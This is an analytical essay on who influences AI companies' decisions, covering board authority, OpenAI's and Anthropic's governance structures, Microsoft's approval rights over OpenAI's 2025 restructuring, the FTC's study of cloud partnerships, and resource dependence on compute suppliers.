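# Influence without a board seat: who shapes the decisions of AI companies and their regulators

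## Boards, shareholders and what counts as influence

AI companies decide when to release a model, how long to test it, whom to sell it to and what to tell governments about it. These decisions affect many people besides the companies' customers. By law, a company's board of directors and the executives it appoints make these decisions, but in practice many others influence them. Investors supply money, and cloud companies rent out computing power. Employees can leave for a rival. Governments buy the products and can also restrict them. Several of these groups also press the legislators and officials who write the rules for AI. This influence is hard to study, partly because most of it happens in private and partly because almost anyone who benefits from a decision can be made to look responsible for it.

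### What a board decides, and for whom

On paper, the shareholders of an ordinary American company elect a board of directors. The board oversees the company, sets its general course, and hires and can dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders also vote on a few fundamental matters, such as a merger or a change to the charter (the company's founding document), but not on products or budgets.

Directors owe legal duties in return. In Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, they must inform themselves properly and put the company and its shareholders ahead of their own interests. Judges there rarely second-guess a business decision that informed directors made in good faith and without a personal stake. This gives directors wide discretion, so a director can listen to an investor, a supplier or a minister and change her mind without breaching any duty. Many boards seem to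 use less discretion than they have. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, discusses an observation by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales that directors tend to believe they must maximise shareholder value and act on that belief.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider more than stockholders' financial interests. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its stock-market listing, the directors must balance those interests with the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and with its stated purpose, the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". This duty does not specify which interest takes priority, and in Delaware only stockholders with a large enough holding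 can sue over how the directors balance them.

A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors serve its mission, and a state attorney general polices them. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. When its board dismissed the chief executive in 2023, the directors answered to no shareholder, and Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in the company, had no right to give them orders, Fortune (2023) reported at the time. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business, which has since become a public benefit corporation, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* quotes Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announcing an unusual term of that change, which bars the directors of the business from considering stockholders' financial interests on safety and security issues. Anthropic's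 directors, by contrast, weigh financial interests against the company's mission.

A share normally carries both a claim on profits and a vote, but a company can separate the two by issuing classes of shares with different rights. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

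Anthropic has separated ownership from voting power about as far as a company can. Zinner (2026), citing the prospectus in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of the company's stock and Google 13.4% after the November 2026 listing, before the underwriters' extra shares slightly diluted both stakes. Neither stake carries a vote on general matters. The seven founders jointly hold a single special share that pays nothing and carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. Members of the public who bought ordinary shares can also vote, but the company warned them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

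### Formal and real authority

The people who hold the votes in a company may not be the ones who make its decisions. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gave economists terms for this difference. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. The paper's opening example is a company's hierarchy, in which shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose.

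Their model explains why this can happen without anyone misbehaving. In it, a board and a chief executive must choose among several projects that at first look identical to both. Each side does some research and ends up understanding either all the projects or none. The chief executive then recommends one. The board, which has the formal right to decide, can approve it, choose another or do nothing.

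A board that understands the projects can choose the one that serves it best. If it doesn't understand them, it has less power than its legal rights suggest. Some of the projects would be disastrous, so choosing at random is worse than choosing none, which earns nothing. The chief executive's preferred project is likely to be tolerable or better, because the chief executive's interests at least partly overlap with the board's, so the board does best to approve it. The chief executive then has real authority over the decision without anyone having been deceived or threatened.

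Some numbers make the size of the effect visible. Suppose the board understands 20% of the decisions that reach it and the chief executive understands 80%, independently of each other. Suppose their favourite projects coincide 60% of the time. The board's favourite is worth 100 to the board, and when the chief executive's favourite is a different project, that one is worth nothing to the board. Out of 100 decisions:

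- In 20 the board understands the choice and takes its own favourite. The chief executive also understands 16 of these, and in about six the two disagree and the board overrules.
- In 64 only the chief executive understands, and the board approves the recommendation. It turns out to be the board's own favourite in about 38 of them.
- In 16 nobody understands, and nothing happens.

The board's average gain per decision is 20 + 38.4 = 58.4. In Aghion and Tirole's notation this is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*, where *E* and *e* are the chances that the board and the executive are informed, *α* is the overlap of interests and *B* is the value of the board's favourite. (The formula here leaves out the cost of the board's research.)

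If the chief executive holds the legal right instead, he takes his own favourite in the 80 cases he understands, which suits the board in 48 of them, and accepts the board's suggestion in the four cases that only the board understands. The board's average falls by 6.4, to 52. Who holds the right matters only in the six or so cases in a hundred where both sides understand the choice and want different things, and those cases account for the whole drop.

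The low figure of six in a hundred is a useful caution for anyone who reads corporate charters for clues about power, but the example treats all decisions as equally important. If the six include whether to release a dangerous model, the right matters a great deal.

The value of the board's power to overrule the chief executive also depends on how much the board knows. If the board understands 50% of decisions instead of 20%, it overrules him 16 times in a hundred, and its average gain is 74. Some of that gain may be lost, because a chief executive who expects to be overruled more often has less reason to do the research. If he then understands only half the decisions, the board's average gain falls to 65. The central trade-off in the model is that closer supervision gives the board more control but reduces the chief executive's initiative.

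Executives can benefit from withholding information from the board. With the original figures, and the same 60% overlap seen from his side, the chief executive can expect 60% of his best outcome when the board is well informed and 80% when it isn't. He can benefit without lying to the board, simply by not making its research easier. Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency also favor the executive, and they remark that directors who wait for the papers to arrive before getting involved usually have to approve the annual report as it stands.

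A board's formal right to decide gives it some influence even when it knows little about a project. It can refuse to approve anything until it sees proof that the project won't do serious harm, which pushes management to produce that proof if it exists. A board can also leave management alone for years and step in only when the stakes outweigh the drawbacks of intervening. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation and compare it to impeachment, where a legislature can take power back from a president but faces serious drawbacks in doing so.

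The model leaves out outsiders. Everyone in it belongs to one hierarchy, and real authority comes from knowing more. An investor or a supplier may know much less than the board and still get its way, if the company needs something from it and refusing would harm the company more than giving in. *Amoral Drift* bases its case on this kind of dependence. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded themselves against profit-minded shareholders but not against "superstakeholders", meaning suppliers, staff and others with a large stake in the company's future profits. Its main example is Sam Altman's return as OpenAI's chief executive days after the board had dismissed him. One episode at one company, under a structure that OpenAI has since changed, is weak evidence for a forecast that both companies will drift towards profit, but it is an excellent illustration of how real authority can come from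 dependence.

### Opportunity, attempt and effect

Claims about influence tend to treat the ability to influence a decision as proof that someone did. Separating three grades of evidence helps avoid this mistake: opportunity, attempt and effect. Opportunity means that someone was in a position to influence a decision, for example through a contract right, a seat in the room or the director's telephone number. Attempt means that they tried, and effect means that the decision came out differently because of them. A contract can establish opportunity and an email can establish an attempt, but a single document is unlikely to establish effect, because that depends on what would have happened otherwise. Zinner makes this distinction when he describes the suppliers that also own Anthropic shares. Their contracts govern when the company can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its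 rent, but he adds that the existence of these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them as pressure. So far, this evidence establishes only opportunity.

An invented case shows how easily the grades can be confused. Larkfield AI has a new model and plans twelve weeks of safety tests. One of its investors, Osprey Partners, owns a tenth of the company and has a board observer, who attends board meetings and receives the papers but has no vote. Osprey wants the model on sale sooner. On Monday an Osprey partner has dinner with the chair of Larkfield's board. On Thursday the board cuts the tests to six weeks, and the value of Osprey's stake goes up.

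Those facts give a journalist a good story but no evidence that Osprey affected the decision. The dinner shows that Osprey had access, and the rise in value shows that it liked the outcome, as did every other shareholder. The safety team may have found on Tuesday that two of its tests duplicated each other, a rival may have announced a release date, or the chief executive may have wanted six weeks all along. An email in which the partner asks the chair for a shorter schedule would show an attempt at influence, but still no effect if the draft board paper already said six weeks on the Friday before the dinner. The case becomes strong only if the record rules out the other explanations, as it would if the draft said twelve weeks until the request arrived, no new test results came in, and two directors recalled changing their votes to keep Osprey's money.

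In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The advocacy site *OpenAI Report Card* points out that an agreement with California's attorney general required the Foundation to add one director from outside the company's board by late October. The site also suggests that the timing looks like a public-relations move during an uproar over safety. The agreement is good evidence for why the Foundation added somebody by the deadline, but it doesn't explain why the Foundation chose Christiano or why he joined that week. The site's evidence for a public-relations motive is mainly the timing and Christiano's background.

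The opposite error is to conclude that there was no influence because no one tried to exert any. In a version of the Larkfield case without the dinner and the email, the company will still need new money in the spring. The chief executive assumes that Osprey won't invest in a firm that delays releasing a finished product, so he deletes the twelve-week plan before the board sees it. The directors unanimously approve six weeks, and they could truthfully swear that no one pressured them. Yet Osprey has affected the decision without trying to, because the tests would have lasted twice as long with a more patient investor.

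Hart and Zingales describe the same mechanism in the stock market, in the argument from which *Amoral Drift* takes its title. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a company and raise profits by dropping its social commitments. A small shareholder who dislikes the plan knows that one small holding won't decide the outcome, feels little responsibility for it, and sells. Directors can foresee this, so they drop the commitments themselves to keep control, and the bid never comes. Anthropic's share structure prevents this, since nobody can buy a majority of its board on the open market, but a company that constantly needs new funding still has to anticipate investors' objections.

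The claim that a company acted in anticipation of an investor's objections is also hard to disprove, because it fits with a lack of evidence that the investor ever objected. It deserves belief only when there is positive evidence for it. Internal messages may mention how the investor would react, or an option may disappear between drafts for no technical reason. The strongest evidence is that the company behaves differently once the investor's leverage has expired. The same tests apply to a ministry that weakens a bill before any lobbyist has contacted it.

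### Advice, bargaining and hidden pressure

Proof that someone influenced a board's decision isn't proof of wrongdoing, because boards are supposed to listen. An investor who has watched three companies botch a product launch may know something the directors don't, and a board that changes its mind after hearing it has done its job. The investor has given advice, which means offering the board reasons and doing nothing to it if it ignores them.

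Someone who bargains with a company offers it something in exchange for the decision they want. An investor might put in another billion if the company accepts certain terms, or a supplier might deliver sooner in return for a longer contract. Both sides can see the offer, and each has the right to give or withhold what it is trading. Governments bargain too. California's attorney general set out in a signed memorandum the conditions on which the state would not object to OpenAI's restructuring. Bargaining leaves the board less free to choose than advice does, sometimes much less, but the people who must judge the deal know that it was made.

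Hidden pressure also ties a decision to a reward or penalty, but conceals this from people entitled to know. Osprey's partner might privately tell Larkfield's chair that the next investment depends on changing the test schedule, and ask him to present the change to his colleagues as a technical matter. The other directors would then vote on the change after being given a false reason for it. A director who argues for a supplier's contract without mentioning that he owns shares in the supplier misleads his colleagues in a similar way, on a smaller scale.

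Kinds of influence can be hard to tell apart, especially advice and pressure. When only one firm can finance a company's computing bill for next year, the chief executive may hear a threat in that firm's friendly suggestion even if none was meant. Many of these cases can be settled by asking whether the two sides could defend the exchange if it were disclosed to the whole board and, where the law requires it, to shareholders or a regulator. Disclosure doesn't settle every case, because a company's open bargaining with a party it can't do without may harm the public more than a hidden favour does, and then the problem is the dependence itself.

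### Who elects the boards

Formal authority is usually easy to look up. The OpenAI Foundation alone appoints the directors of OpenAI's business, but accounts differ on who can remove them. According to Transformer's report of the attorney general's announcement, only the Foundation can, while Not For Private Gain, an advocacy campaign that followed the restructuring closely, describes that power as non-exclusive. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had completed its listing on November 20. A body of trustees with no financial stake elects most of its board. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), from May, describes a class of shares with ten votes each and a separate right to elect a majority of directors, and Elon Musk controls that class. At all five companies, except perhaps Google, ordinary public shareholders cannot choose most of the board against the wishes of the founders,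 trustees or nonprofit in charge. Google's founders hold close to half of the vote.

| Company | Who formally elects the board, late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints all directors of the for-profit company. |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; shareholders elect three, and the founders hold 50.1% of that vote. |
| Google (Alphabet) | Shareholders elect all directors; Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold roughly half the votes through ten-vote shares. |
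| Meta | Shareholders elect all directors; Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes through ten-vote shares. |
| SpaceX (includes xAI) | Class B shareholders elect a majority and all shareholders elect the rest; Elon Musk controls both votes. |

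## Investors' vetoes, information rights and conditions on funding

An investor that cannot elect a director can still secure a say in a company's decisions through its investment contract. The strongest such term is a veto right, which requires the company to get the investor's consent before taking listed steps, such as a merger. A consultation right is weaker because the company must hear the investor's view but may ignore it. A right to advance notice only requires the company to tell the investor what it is about to do, which gives the investor some time to object. A board observer gets both notice and a chance to speak.

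Exclusivity terms settle a decision in advance. A company that has agreed to rent computing power from only one supplier for five years cannot choose another during that time. An investor can also make part of the funding conditional on the company doing a particular thing by a particular date.

None of these terms lets an investor run the company. A veto gives an investor formal authority, but only to block decisions. The other terms give the investor information, remove one of the board's options, or change the consequences of a choice the board still makes. How much real authority an investor gains depends on the circumstances. The fullest public evidence on this comes from Microsoft's investment in OpenAI.

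### Microsoft's approval rights

In 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit set up a for-profit partnership that could take outside investment in return for a capped share of profits. In July of that year, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. Fortune (2019) reported that the companies did not disclose the exact terms, though OpenAI's chairman, Greg Brockman, described Microsoft's holding as significant but not a majority.

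Many of the details emerged years later in a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission and Microsoft of helping it do so. The technology news site GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from the case, a partial record that Musk's side had selected to support his claims. The judge dismissed all the claims after the jury's advisory verdict, according to Dechert, the law firm that defended Microsoft. The exhibits are still good evidence of what the contracts contained.

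An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 lists approval rights for Microsoft over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, distributions to the partners, and any merger or dissolution. These decisions needed the approval of a majority of the limited partners (investors who put money into a partnership but do not manage it). The majority was weighted by how much each partner had contributed, and Microsoft had contributed 85%.

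If Microsoft's $1 billion was 85% of the capital, the total was about $1.18 billion, and the other limited partners had together put in about $176 million. The investors' approval of a merger required more than 50% of the capital, so with 85% Microsoft could give or withhold that approval alone, even if every other investor disagreed. It would not have had this power if each investor had one vote instead of votes weighted by capital.

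Under a simple majority rule, an investor can block a decision if it holds at least half of the capital. To remove Microsoft's veto, the other investors would have had to raise their combined contribution from $176 million to more than $1 billion while Microsoft added nothing. Instead, Microsoft invested about $2 billion more in 2021 and in 2023 agreed to invest another $10 billion. Michael Wetter, a corporate development executive at Microsoft, acknowledged that the company had at one point contributed 98% of the capital, according to GeekWire's coverage of the trial in May 2026.

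Wetter had also testified in a deposition that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI, but he confirmed that its approval rights covered turning OpenAI's for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. Microsoft had no vote for directors, and Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's investors as having no vote on management decisions. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the jury that the agreements gave his company broad access to OpenAI's technology without operational control, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI* (2026). Microsoft could not have ordered OpenAI to release a model or dismiss a researcher. But the nonprofit's board, which had that kind of authority, could not change the company's structure without Microsoft's agreement, a power that the phrase "zero voting rights" leaves out.

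Microsoft's veto over Major Decisions evidently did not cover the choice of chief executive, since OpenAI's board did not consult Microsoft when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023.

A separate agreement from 2019 affected OpenAI's ordinary business more directly. The judge summarised it among the undisputed facts in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive supplier of cloud computing and received an exclusive licence to commercialise one of its models for a year. OpenAI could not make that model open source during the year, although its founders had said they would seek to open source their technology for the public benefit. The restriction was narrow, but it applied directly to the release of a model, unlike any of the Major Decisions in the memo.

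### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would replace its capped-profit structure. This was a change of structure, so it needed Microsoft's approval.

Three months later, a second investor made part of its funding conditional on a deadline. On March 31, 2025, SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), the first $10 billion was due in April. The second payment, in December, would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI had completed a recapitalisation (in effect, an exchange of investors' old claims for new ones) by the end of the year, or in certain circumstances early in 2026, and $10 billion if it had not. Only $20 billion of the total therefore depended on the recapitalisation, although GeekWire describes the financing as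 unable to proceed without the conversion.

SoftBank's condition gave OpenAI a financial reason to restructure by the deadline, without SoftBank needing a veto. OpenAI had already announced the restructuring, and it could still have kept its old structure and taken less money. But the condition made Microsoft's consent much more valuable, because OpenAI would lose $20 billion if Microsoft withheld consent past the deadline.

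Microsoft and OpenAI had to agree on how much of the new company Microsoft's old claims were worth. Those claims had ceilings. The judge's summary gives them as $20 billion on the 2019 investment, $12 billion on the one from 2021 and initially $60 billion on the one from 2023, or $92 billion in all. A claim with a ceiling is a larger share of a cheap company than of an expensive one, which probably helps to explain why the two sides' bankers were so far apart. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion. Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, put it at $353 billion. As a crude illustration, $92 billion is 52% of Morgan Stanley's upper figure and 26% of Goldman's. (A proper valuation would also allow for when Microsoft could expect the money, and for the chance that it would never reach the ceilings.)

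A non-binding memorandum of September 11 set Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at 32.5% and allowed 45 days to finalise terms. When the deal closed on October 28, Microsoft held about 27%. It had given up no shares, but the 27% takes account of OpenAI's recent funding rounds, which the earlier figure excluded. If new investors receive about 17% of the enlarged company, Microsoft's share falls to about 83% of 32.5%, or 27%. Microsoft (2025) valued the stake at approximately $135 billion in its announcement of the deal.

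According to the same announcement, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI with any new computing capacity, as well as any claim to OpenAI's consumer hardware. It also agreed that OpenAI could develop some products with other companies and release some open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and extended Microsoft's rights to its models and products through 2032.

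OpenAI's nonprofit board, which was supposed to put its mission ahead of investors, also gave up a substantial power. Under the earlier terms, it could have cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of work). The new terms required an independent panel of experts to verify any such declaration and extended Microsoft's rights to models built after it.

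The veto very likely improved Microsoft's terms, but nobody outside the negotiation can calculate by how much. The contract allowed Microsoft to block the restructuring, and Fortune (2025) reported that the restructuring went through once OpenAI had regulators' approval and had addressed Microsoft's concerns. But OpenAI also wanted changes to its cloud and licensing contracts, which Microsoft could have refused without any veto over structure. Microsoft also had reason to settle, since its large claim on OpenAI would probably be worth less if OpenAI lost $20 billion of funding.

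Wetter testified at the trial that Microsoft had never rejected a request for approval. This is weak evidence that Microsoft didn't influence OpenAI's decisions, because OpenAI had good reason to settle Microsoft's objections before making a formal request. In 2025, the two companies negotiated first.

OpenAI had met SoftBank's condition by the end of 2025, and SoftBank made its part of the second payment on December 26, alongside co-investors, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) shows that its next commitment, of $30 billion in February 2026, was subject only to customary closing conditions. Microsoft's exclusive rights shrank further that April, when Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence would no longer be exclusive and that OpenAI could serve its products through any cloud provider.

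Investors can set conditions on funding without writing them into a contract. GeekWire reports that in 2022 Altman told OpenAI's employees that Nadella and Microsoft's chief technology officer wanted to see $100 million in revenue to justify the next investment, which might be as much as $10 billion. Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, testified that Altman told her the target was important to keep Microsoft investing. Her notes from the time record it as the most-cited goal inside the company, and OpenAI expanded its sales team. This evidence is second-hand on what Microsoft demanded, but much better on what OpenAI's staff believed and how the company responded.

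### The Federal Trade Commission's study

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, examined three partnerships, including ones that litigation had not exposed in detail. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer written questions about their business, management and relations with other companies, even when it has no specific law enforcement purpose. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. It demanded the investment agreements, including any side letters, and documents showing how far each company influenced its partner's decisions on launching products, setting prices and hiring staff. It also asked for the subjects and dates of regular meetings.

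The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes at least one partnership that let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the AI developer, and at least one that gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. The staff concluded that the companies had used such rights to differing extents, and that the rights differed in how much they could affect a developer's daily operations. The contract rights alone therefore don't show how much a cloud company intervened.

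A company can also consult an investor that has no formal right to be consulted. In January 2023, according to messages GeekWire obtained from the court file, Altman asked Nadella whether he had a preference about when OpenAI should start charging for ChatGPT. Nadella replied that sooner was best. Altman had already said he hoped to be ready by the end of the month, and the paid version appeared on February 1. There is no sign that Nadella's reply changed the date.

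Some terms the FTC staff found leave less to discretion. One partnership effectively required the developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud at parity with those it sold directly. The developer could not release a new model itself before launching it on the partner's cloud, and it could not keep a substantially better version for its own customers. One cloud company kept an internal list of what it had sought as "parity". It marked simultaneous access to new models as its core request, but the list also covered prices, marketing and the pay of sales staff.

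In all three partnerships, the AI company committed to spend money on the investor's cloud. According to press reports cited by the staff, Anthropic committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon, which had invested $8 billion, and $3 billion with Google, which had invested $2.55 billion. A good part of the investment therefore returned to the investor as revenue. One cloud company noted internally that its risk was limited because, if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the equipment or put it to its own use.

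The investors also received information from their partners. One cloud company saw weekly revenue trends and customer updates from its partner, and at least one contract explicitly required the exchange of financial and performance information. Another document described a partnership as a kind of crystal ball for the future needs of AI infrastructure. One cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Because all three investors also develop AI models that may compete with those of their partners, this information is more sensitive than the quarterly accounts an ordinary shareholder receives.

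The law required the FTC to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, so the published report is heavily redacted. The staff wrote that one partnership gave the cloud company input on something, but the subject is redacted. Other redactions hide which company wrote a document or held a right. Readers can learn that a right to advance notice existed in at least one of three partnerships, but they usually cannot match a right to a company, let alone to a decision. This is a serious loss for the study of influence, because the FTC had asked almost exactly the right questions in its orders.

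Two commissioners voted to publish the report but objected to its fifth section, on possible effects on competition. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called that section speculation, argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions, and advised readers to skip it or treat it with great scepticism. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared his concerns and suggested that a future study might look at whether contracts between such companies impose design requirements that restrict speech. Neither commissioner dissented from the separate section containing the findings on consultation, parity and data. The staff wrote that they had not assessed whether anyone broke the law.

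### Observers and shares without votes

After the crisis of November 2023, Microsoft took a non-voting observer seat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. It gave up the seat in July 2024, as competition authorities were examining the partnership more closely. Apple, another OpenAI partner, had also planned to take an observer seat but was then expected not to.

An observer hears what directors are worried about before they have made up their minds, and can speak while they are doing so. American courts have accepted that observers can significantly influence a board's discussions, according to Groza and Oudin, in *Big Tech-Small AI Partnerships*, a commentary by two legal scholars that appeared the week after Microsoft withdrew. They thought Microsoft might have been able to use the seat to press its wishes on OpenAI, given how heavily OpenAI relied on its cloud, but that it would be a stretch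 to say one non-voting member controlled the board. (The UK's competition authority asked similar questions in its own merger inquiry.)

Giving up its observer seat may not have changed much for Microsoft. OpenAI replaced observers with regular meetings for its main partners, and a Microsoft spokesperson said that the company would continue to receive information. But Microsoft could no longer sit in on the directors' deliberations, and a briefing afterwards can't replace that. Microsoft had also had a less direct link to the board through Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, who sat on the boards of both companies at once for more than three years, until 2023. As a director of OpenAI he had a vote, though he did not hold the seat on Microsoft's behalf.

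In their 2024 analysis of Microsoft's control over OpenAI, Groza and Oudin also wrote that Microsoft's stake had carried no governance rights until the observer arrived. The 2019 memo shows otherwise, but it did not become public until the lawsuit, so the two specialists were unaware of the strongest right Microsoft had.

Their mistake is a reason for care with Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic. The FTC staff cited press reports that both companies held non-voting shares. An investor with only non-voting shares can't elect directors, but a separate contract could still require its consent to a merger or entitle it to notice of a new model. The staff found rights of this general kind in at least one of the three partnerships, but the redactions hide whether Anthropic's were among them.

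### When an ordinary protection becomes decisive

Most of these terms have a legitimate purpose. Someone who invests $1 billion without a vote has to trust the people who control the company not to merge it with another firm at a bad price, pay its cash out to other partners or dissolve it. OpenAI's Major Decisions closely match those risks. Without such protection, an investor would probably ask for a board seat or a much larger share of the profits, or decline to invest. Holyoak remarked that some of the FTC staff's findings may match how other markets work. Groza and Oudin add that a contract preserves more of an AI developer's incentive to innovate than a merger would, because the companies stay separate businesses.

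This is a good defence of the terms at the time of signing, but their effect can be very different a few years later. A veto over restructuring is of little use to an investor while the company is happy with its structure. It becomes decisive when the company needs to do something on the list, has no other way to get the same result, and would lose more from delay than the investor would. By the spring of 2025, OpenAI needed to restructure to collect the full $40 billion, and it could not restructure without Microsoft's consent. Delay would have hurt both companies, but OpenAI had a deadline, while Microsoft could have kept its existing claims and licences.

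Weaker terms can become decisive in the same way. Suppose a developer has promised parity and finishes a model in March, but its partner's cloud cannot host the model until May. The public release then has to wait until May, although nobody asked for a delay. If the developer's safety team wanted two more months of testing, the clause would have helped by giving it that time. Advance notice matters little unless the investor has something to withhold. If the investor also supplies the computers on which the new model will run, notice gives it time to raise an objection that the developer has to take seriously.

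The effect of a right also depends on how many investors share it. If fifty investors had each contributed 2% of OpenAI's capital in 2019, the same clause would have protected them against a bad merger, but 25 of them would have had to agree to block one. So no single investor could have held up the 2025 restructuring to get better terms for itself.

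## Dependence on suppliers of computing power and money

A supplier can influence an AI company without a vote, a veto or even a right to be notified, because a company that badly needs what it provides has good reason to keep it happy. The management scholars Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik built a general theory, called resource dependence, on this observation in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). In their theory, an outsider has more power over an organisation when the resource it provides is more important, when it has more discretion over that resource, and when the organisation has fewer alternatives.

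If one condition is missing, the other two may give a supplier little power. A bakery can't work without water and can buy it from only one company, but that company has little power over the bakery if the law requires it to supply everyone at a fixed price.

### Importance, discretion and alternatives

Pfeffer and Salancik judged a resource's importance partly by how much of an organisation's activity it accounts for, and partly by whether the organisation could carry on without it. Compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models, is important in both ways. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that this was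 58% of the company's revenue for the quarter. Shortages also quickly affect customers. The analyst Nick Patience cites a November 2026 survey in which 62% of companies using Anthropic's Claude said that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous month.

A supplier has discretion if it can decide who gets the resource and on what terms. In 2017 OpenAI asked Microsoft for 10,000 servers to train a system to play the video game Dota 2. A Microsoft executive told Nadella that the cost made the deal a "non-starter", and Microsoft declined, according to emails that GeekWire found in the court file. Microsoft had complete discretion, but its refusal didn't stop the project, because OpenAI went to Google instead.

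In 2016 OpenAI was running its research on Amazon's cloud, but Sam Altman objected to Amazon's terms, especially the marketing commitments it wanted. Microsoft offered $50 million of compute over three years, and OpenAI switched. Early in 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, complained that OpenAI was treating his company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" (the chips that do most AI computing), which suggests that Microsoft had no influence over OpenAI at the time. The exclusive cloud contract of 2019 changed that, because OpenAI could no longer leave for a rival as it had left Amazon.

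### OpenAI's revenue target and the price of ChatGPT

By 2022 OpenAI met all three conditions. It needed a great deal of money and compute, Microsoft was free to refuse the next investment, and the contract barred OpenAI from using another cloud provider. Few other investors could have provided $10 billion, though Gulf state funds have since become large investors. Nadella later testified that nobody else had been willing to fund OpenAI, but as the head of a company on trial he had an interest in saying so.

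Altman told staff that year that Microsoft would invest again only if OpenAI reached $100 million in revenue. This is the best-documented case of a supplier's influence on OpenAI's priorities. It clearly counts as an opportunity and was probably also an attempt, but Murati's evidence of what Microsoft demanded is second-hand. An executive who wants his staff to focus on sales may find it convenient to attribute the demand to an investor.

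The evidence that the target had an effect is reasonably good, but limited to OpenAI's commercial work. The company expanded its sales team and built up its business with corporate customers. Some of this might have happened anyway. In February 2021, while negotiating an earlier investment, Altman had written to Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". He therefore wanted revenue before the target was set, although he may have wanted it to please Microsoft. GeekWire's account does not connect the target to a shorter safety test or an earlier release. We also cannot know whether Microsoft would have withheld the money if OpenAI had missed the target, because ChatGPT's sudden success came before the two companies closed the deal.

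The evidence on ChatGPT subscriptions is weaker. Nadella had an opportunity to exert influence, since he raised the subject himself shortly before that deal. When Altman asked for his preference, Nadella answered that sooner was best. This was at most a mild attempt at influence, because he was answering a question and attached no condition in the messages now public. It had no visible effect, and legal issues delayed the launch slightly past Altman's own target.

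The same messages suggest that Microsoft also mattered as a supplier. Altman wrote that the only real reason to rush was that OpenAI was "just so out of capacity". He later told Nadella that the service had reached its limit of six million daily users and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. Microsoft was the exclusive supplier of the capacity that had run out. The shortage therefore seems to have affected the timing more than Microsoft's opinion did. This is an effect of dependence, but it isn't evidence that Microsoft used the shortage to get its way.

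### Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI

Nadella, in turn, was worried about Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI. In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest a further $10 billion, he warned colleagues by email against letting OpenAI do to Microsoft what Microsoft had done to IBM, GeekWire reported from the trial. IBM had bought the operating system for its personal computer from Microsoft in the early 1980s. Microsoft kept the right to sell the system to other manufacturers and eventually became the more valuable company.

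Nadella testified that Microsoft's investment in OpenAI was a "one-way door". Microsoft couldn't afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it diverted scarce computing resources from its own AI teams. He described this as "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", and said he had therefore wanted to secure access to the technology the partnership produced.

In resource dependence theory, when two organizations depend on each other, the one that needs the other less has more power. Which company needed the other more in 2022 probably depended on the time horizon. OpenAI needed its next investment within months, whereas Microsoft risked having no comparable technology of its own in ten years. The side with the more urgent need usually has to concede more in a negotiation, so Microsoft could have set a revenue target despite Nadella's fears.

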